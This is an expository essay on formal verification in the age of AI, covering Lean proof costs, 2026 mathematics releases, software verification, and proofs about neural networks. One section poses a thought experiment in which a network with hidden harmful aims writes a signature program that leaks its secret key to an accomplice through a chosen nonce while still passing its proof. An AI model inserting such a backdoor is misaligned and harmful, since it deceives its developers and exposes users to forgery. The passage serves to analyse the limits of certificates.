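|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| With step-by-step judging | 31 | 4 | 65 |

The judging removed 40 wrong answers but also 25 right ones, and it used about 8.5 times as much output text as a single attempt. Using the same amount of output for eight attempts, and answering only when enough of them agreed, did almost as well. This method also answered 35 questions and got 29 right, compared with 31 for the judging, a difference well within chance.

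Many of the refusals happened because the system failed to rewrite the solution properly, so no judge assessed the mathematics. In one test run of 100 problems, this happened in 52 of the 88 that the system completed. A right answer also didn't guarantee a sound argument. Of the accepted arguments, 88% reached the right answer, but other language models that read them without knowing the correct answers approved between 61% and 68%. No person checked those verdicts, and stronger models would probably do better at every stage.

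Requiring a Lean proof also loses some correct answers that the system can find but not formalize. A network judge accepts some wrong answers, and nobody knows which ones, whereas an error in a Lean-checked result has to come from the formal statement or the trusted base.

### What OpenAI did when nobody required a proof

OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases show how much formal checking a laboratory does voluntarily. In August it published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. Its Navier–Stokes proof in September also came with one. OpenAI says its agents took about 88 hours to find that proof and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize it, so formalization lengthened the work by about a fifth.

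The October 6 release was much larger, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the release covered roughly 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000.

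This time only some of the papers came with Lean proofs. Xena puts the share with some Lean code at around 45%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalized main results for 719 papers, or 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and excluding the 38 or so whose code doesn't state the main theorem leaves about 252, or 35% of 722, which is close to Quanta's figure. There are about two papers per problem, so none of these figures is the share of problems whose solution Lean has checked.

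A laboratory with some of the best provers in the world therefore published more than half of its papers without a formal proof, but it promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Proving the first paper's main theorem in Lean would have required repairing the argument, or would have been impossible if the error made the theorem false.

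The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. About 325 papers had some Lean code and about 397 had none. If OpenAI had been equally likely to withdraw either kind, and the three withdrawals were independent, the chance that all three would come from the group without Lean code is about 17%. But all three came from one mistake, and for a single withdrawal the chance is about 55%. The two groups may also differ in other ways. OpenAI may have formalized the results that were easiest to formalize, and if formalizing a paper revealed an error, it could have corrected or dropped the paper before release. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs in the first days, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

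The release also doesn't explain why the other papers lacked Lean proofs. OpenAI hasn't said what the existing formalizations cost, so the reason could be expense, haste, or definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain.

### How far the price has fallen

The Kepler conjecture shows how much work a formal proof used to take. Thomas Hales published a proof in 2005, after referees had spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. He then led a project to formalize it, which took about a decade and 20 work-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40,000 hours, or about five minutes for each of the formal proof's 500,000 lines. The dates below for AI projects come mostly from Hales, and the last one comes from Quanta Magazine.

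| Date | What was formalized | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (published) | Kepler conjecture | 20 work-years, 500,000 lines |
| September 2025 | prime number theorem | AI, with human guidance whenever it got stuck |
| January 2026 | large parts of a topology textbook | two weeks, 130,000 lines |
| March 2026 | sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 500,000 lines, which pruning later cut to 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, 13 million lines |
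| November 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem again | 30 hours |

Line counts overstate the size of the recent projects because AI-written proofs are very repetitive. The time needed for one fixed theorem is a better guide, and for Fermat's Last Theorem it fell almost ninefold in two months. However, the 30-hour figure doesn't show whether computing costs also fell, since more agents could have done the same work in less time.

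*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, tries to calculate the saving for OpenAI's September proof. It starts from a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. The post assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, which gives

166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work,

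compared with 17 hours for the AI. The post calls this a fall of four orders of magnitude, but it compares hours of paid work with hours on a clock, during which a large number of processors may have been running. One reader's comment puts the computing at one or two million dollars, without giving a source. At that price the saving would be only about tenfold.

Costs are clearer for smaller tasks, and they are low. A Putnam problem in h1 cost about a dollar, for example, and CryptoProver's main run cost $467.

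Human review, the main alternative, has not become cheaper in the same way. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems, and the corrected version grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal proof confirmed it in November 2026. Axiom reported that it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

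### Kleppmann's prediction and the objections to it

Martin Kleppmann, who predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, first compares the cost of verifying software with the damage its bugs would do. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate and $800 a day, a 10,000-line program would cost $4 million to verify. In most software, bugs would do less damage than that, and developers have even less reason to pay because much of the damage falls on users. Kleppmann also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

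If AI can write the proofs, verification becomes worth its price for many more programs. AI also creates new demand for verification, because somebody has to review the code it writes, and a proof could replace that review. Kleppmann therefore expects the main obstacle to be cultural, since developers will have to realise that the methods have become practical.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from attack, also argues that AI will reduce the effort of verification, but probably not by enough. Its most specific objection is that the effort appears to grow with the square of the amount of code, an inference from limited data on seL4 and similar projects. If 10,000 lines took 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000, or 200 if AI made the work ten times as fast. On this basis, the essay predicts that verification will be feasible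 only for programs well under 500,000 lines unless there is a major effort to speed it up.

Progress in 2026 has exceeded the speed-up that the essay thought most plausible, which was three to ten times within a few years. One of its candidate projects was the 55,000-line compression library zlib, which by its formula would take about 600 person-years to verify without AI and 60 with a tenfold speed-up. In October 2026 Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which is much smaller, follows the published standard. However, nobody has shown that the effort no longer grows with the square of the code's size. Most of the verified programs are still small compared with Linux, which has 40 million lines.

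The essay's other objections don't depend on the price of proofs:

- Some languages have no exact definition to prove anything about. Banks and governments still use COBOL, for example, but every vendor's version is different.
- Verified software can be less convenient. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, produces slower programs than its rivals because nobody has verified some of their more aggressive optimisations.
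- Replacing existing software takes work. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but applications would need rewriting to use it in place of the popular OpenSSL.
- Each new feature needs a new proof.
- Everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from its verification, while its maintainers bear most of the cost.

AI can reduce some of these burdens by rewriting applications or updating proofs. An AI company can also pay to verify open-source libraries, as Anthropic did when it and Theorem verified code from 123 of them. Kleppmann concedes that the specification remains a problem. The essay cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud division.

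### Who uses it so far

Adoption is easiest to see among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he learned Lean in about ten hours of classes and was probably the worst student. In February 2026 a colleague suggested that language models could formalize their papers, and within a month they had formalized two. More than a dozen people in their research community have since verified their own papers. One of them had no experience with Lean before March and has now produced several million lines with AI.

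Taylor uses Lean during research as well as afterwards. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Checking each part as it is finished lets the team take bigger risks with the next. Lean Pool, a collection of Lean projects assembled by hand by its maintainers, contains 406 projects with 14.9 million lines. Its size gives an idea of the volume of work, but not of how many mathematicians do it.

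In software, most of the prominent results of 2026 came from AI companies, security firms and researchers who chose their own targets. These results show that verification has become affordable for certain programs. A year after Kleppmann's prediction, the cost has largely fallen as he expected, but there is little evidence yet that ordinary development teams have started to use verification.

### What a developer still gives up

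Hand-written rules and models small enough for people to understand tend to do worse than large neural networks on difficult tasks. Generate-and-verify systems avoid most of this disadvantage because a large network finds the proofs. People need to understand only the statement and the checker, which doesn't have to be good at finding proofs.

Systems that pair neural networks with formal checkers have success rates that compete with those of English-language proofs in much of contest mathematics, and they are doing well on research problems too. The extra cost and delay are modest for a short proof and may be considerable for a long one. People also have to check that the formal statement is right, and very large proofs need powerful computers to check.

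The biggest sacrifice in requiring proofs is coverage. Developers give up tasks that nobody can state exactly and, for now, many problems in combinatorics and geometry. In software, they may also have to give up some speed, familiar libraries, or the freedom to add a feature without proving it correct.

A strict rule also delays correct work. If OpenAI had published only papers with Lean code in October, it would have avoided one sign error, which came to light within a day, but it would have delayed about 400 papers. Mathematicians can correct a paper after it appears, so the delay might not be worth it for them. A mistake in a messaging app's encryption code could expose users before anyone notices, so a few hundred dollars for a proof is cheap in that case.

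## What a certificate does and does not reveal about the network

People who receive a result from a neural network may want to know that it is correct, to understand it, or to understand the network that produced it. They can have one of these without the others. For example, the factors 83 and 97 show that 8051 is not prime, and writing 8051 as 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7), explains why it splits so neatly. Neither shows how a network that proposed the factors found them. It may have tried one prime after another, spotted the squares, or reproduced an answer from its training data. The premise that the guarantee does not depend on the network applies only to whether the result is correct.

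### A valid proof from a network with harmful aims

Suppose training has given a network an aim its developers don't want and don't know about, such as gaining control of their computers. They choose a theorem, state it in Lean using only definitions from Mathlib, and ask the network for a proof. The network returns one, and several kernels accept it.

The theorem is true regardless of the network's goals. The Lean and Mathlib communities used four criteria to certify the Riemann proof, and none of them concerns its author.

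The proof reveals almost nothing about the aim, because a harmless network would have had to satisfy the same checker. Say the developers think there is a 10% chance that the network is harmful, and that either kind of network would find a valid proof 80% of the time. After they see the proof, the chance that the network is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 10%,

exactly what it was before. They have learned only that the network can prove the theorem. If it had returned nothing, they could not tell whether it had failed to find a proof or had withheld one.

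Programs give a harmful network more room than theorems do, since people run a program after checking it. Digital signatures are a good example. In one common type, the signing program holds a secret number x. For each message it picks a fresh random number k and calculates

s = k + e · x,

keeping only the remainder after division by a public prime q. The number e comes from the message and from a public value that depends on k. Anyone can use s and that public value to check the signature without knowing x or k.

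If the specification requires only that every signature pass this check, a network could write a program that calculates k from the message by a formula known to an accomplice. Every signature would still pass, and a proof that they all pass would still be valid. As a toy example, let q = 101, k = 20, e = 5 and the secret number x = 37. Then 20 + 5 × 37 = 205, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 101. The accomplice, who knows k, can solve 3 = 20 + 5x modulo 101 to get x = 37 and then use it to forge signatures.

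The developers can close this gap by also specifying how the program chooses k. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, calculates k from the secret key and the message by a fixed rule, so a specification can determine every bit of the signature. The network then cannot change the output, but it still affects how long the program takes, and attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from timings. The guarantee is independent of the network only for behaviour that the specification covers. For everything else, users rely on the network or on people who read and test the code.

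How well a certificate protects against hidden flaws depends on who wrote the program as well as who wrote the proof. The no-crash theorems that Claude proved for 123 open-source libraries leave most of each library's behaviour unspecified. But people wrote those libraries, so a network with harmful aims could have added a hidden flaw only through its bug fixes. If a network writes the whole program, an equally narrow theorem gives much less protection.

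### Whether people understand the proofs they accept

Mathematicians had proofs they couldn't follow before they had neural networks. *Ken Kunen* (2011), a survey of the logician's work in algebra, discusses proofs from a conventional search program called OTTER. Some of them show that a single equation implies all the laws of group theory, which studies operations that can be undone, such as rotations. William McCune found one such equation:

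[w((x⁻¹w)⁻¹z)] [(yz)⁻¹y] = x.

Anyone who knows the group laws can quickly confirm the equation, because the first bracket simplifies to xz and the second to z⁻¹. Deriving the laws from the equation is much harder, and proofs of this kind tend to be convoluted strings of substitutions. Kunen thought that people who use theorem-proving programs should look for a proof that humans can understand whenever that is reasonable.

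The proof of the Riemann hypothesis poses the same problem on a far larger scale. Its 17 million lines contained no comments, according to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a paper. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary language, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to release it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Two days after the release, nobody could explain the whole argument.

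Mathematicians could already follow its outline, however. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, describes one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it:

1. The estimate limits the size of certain sums over prime numbers. Over long stretches of x, they stay below x raised to a power only slightly greater than 1/2.
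2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that limit, so there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on, zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea behind the estimate. An older proof of a similar statement, about curves over finite number systems, used polynomials with repeated roots, such as (x − 2)³. The whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. Claude's idea was to imitate one with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

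On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the approximate length of its two editions and reports that the compact one passed all six kernels he ran on it. The table also shows how long each version would take to read at ten seconds a line, an optimistic pace for Lean.

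| Version | Lines | Reading time at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 23 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 21 weeks |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 5 weeks |

Most of the original length therefore came from how the proof was written, not from the theorem itself. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one.

Shortening the code doesn't by itself explain the proof. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models. The November 22 draft has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the overall argument but has to rely on Lean for the hardest parts. The shorter proof came after this draft and may make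 the missing parts easier to write.

Mathematicians had an explanation of Fermat's Last Theorem before they had a formal proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard writes that, mathematically, Anthropic's formalization "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and the Lean code follows the early literature on it. He thinks the work matters because it shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages in days. Machines could soon check new research as it appears and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. Buzzard is continuing his own project because he also promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to create a document for exploring the modern proof.

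Anthropic's code can't go straight into Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the library did not accept reviews by AI as of September, and its human reviewers were reluctant to read AI-written code. Proofs had become quick to write, but people still needed time to read them. About 3,000 proposed changes were open, more than 600 of them in the active review queue.

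In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn against formalizing everything as quickly as possible. They are generally optimistic about AI and want a formal version of nearly all mathematics, but they argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, and that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none. Their main example is sphere packing. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formalization that a group of mathematicians was working on. The group tried to clean up the code for the eight-dimensional case, found it more trouble than it was worth, and replaced it with their own version, also written with AI. Avigad and colleagues say that much of the value of formalizing by hand comes from improving definitions along the way, so that later work can build on them.

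This argument is most convincing for theorems that nobody seriously doubted. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean check mattered for the Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. It mattered even more for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge had not released the version in ordinary language. The Riemann code was rewritten quickly, which also suggests that poor code can be improved. Still, a short, valid proof can have definitions that are no use to anyone else, and only further work by mathematicians will show whether the definitions in this one are useful.

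### Rudin's case for models that people can follow

For some decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people need to understand the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones that come with a separate explanation. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

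- male and 18 to 20 years old,
- 21 to 23 years old with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

Rudin objects that a separate explanation of a model can't be entirely faithful to it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and nobody knows when. A certificate avoids this problem because it shows that the answer is right without describing how the network reached it.

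A certificate helps only partly with information the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it. A judge who could read a specification would see the omission, but not how far to adjust the result.

A proof can be valid even if its data are wrong. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has at least one mistake about 73% of the time (1 − 0.99^130). Opaque models are also hard to debug. One medical network had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identifies the equipment rather than the illness. A checker might reject a wrong answer from such a network, but it wouldn't reveal the flaw behind it, which would still affect tasks without a checker.

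The main difficulty is that some answers can't be checked. For example, no certificate can show today that someone will be arrested within two years. In such cases, generate-and-verify systems can't replace the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. In her work on failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm. Nobody has an interpretable model that writes Lean proofs as well as the best language models. Olympiad geometry comes closest to an exception, since HAGeo solved 28 of 30 problems using hand-written rules for adding points. Rudin suggests a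 law against opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Such a law could rule out COMPAS but would hardly affect theorem provers.

### Proving properties of the network itself

One can also prove that an opaque network always behaves in a particular way, for example that more prior offences never lower its predicted risk. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes such properties. For some networks that make estimates for databases, the tools must show that a larger input always gives a larger output.

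Most of these tools calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. It has two neurons. One outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two, so its output is the distance of x from 0 and never exceeds 1. The simplest method works forward through the layers:

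1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The limit of 2 is correct, but it is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The method allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, although one of them is always 0. A better method limits each neuron by a straight line in x. On this range, the first neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's at most (1 − x)/2. When the method adds them, x cancels:

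(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

When straight-line bounds are too loose to prove a property, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and calculates bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. Each neuron that can switch between 0 and a positive output may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could require 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

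The competition's networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Two vision transformers | classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |

The VGGNet16 properties concern only whether small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel, can change the network's answer. The two transformers in the table have the same basic architecture as language models, but they are tiny because their designers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. AlphaGeometry's network, which is small for a prover, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as they do.

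The competition's verdicts are also weaker than Lean's. Under its rules, a tool's claim that a property holds stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing but doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks compute with rounded numbers.

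Larger verifiers would still need an exact property to prove. Nobody knows how to write "this network has no harmful aims" as a condition on its outputs, so these methods can't yet detect the harmful network in the thought experiment.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verification tools use only a network's general design, not the method that particular network has learned for its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding the learned method would make proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method from the network's parameters.

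Gross and colleagues trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers found that a network gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 12, 50, 49, 7, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight, 49 gets about 22%, and the others get almost none.

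The proofs have two parts. A program uses the network's parameters to calculate a minimum accuracy, and a general argument shows that the result is valid for every network of this design. The program has to use the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation of how the network works doesn't cover. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
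|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths and check a much smaller set of inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, the shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network. The parts the team could not shorten were mostly those they did not understand. Among proofs of similar length, those about networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

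*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses certificates to compare explanations of how networks combine two rearrangements of five objects. Neither of two earlier explanations led to a useful guarantee. The paper's new explanation led to a proof that took a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The explanation is still incomplete, because it gave weaker results for the rest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, with a formal proof, how another small network adds numbers, including a layer that earlier work had left unexplained.

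Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to longer proofs. Suppose each stage of a calculation adds an error of up to 1% and might double earlier errors. After ten stages, the worst-case error is more than 1,000%, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a single-layer network, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

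People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, so it counts the influence of all the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total influence. A change in training raised this to 80% but made the description about 20% less accurate. The method gave useful guarantees for individual layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, about one-ninetieth the size of AlphaProof's network, but none for the model as a whole.
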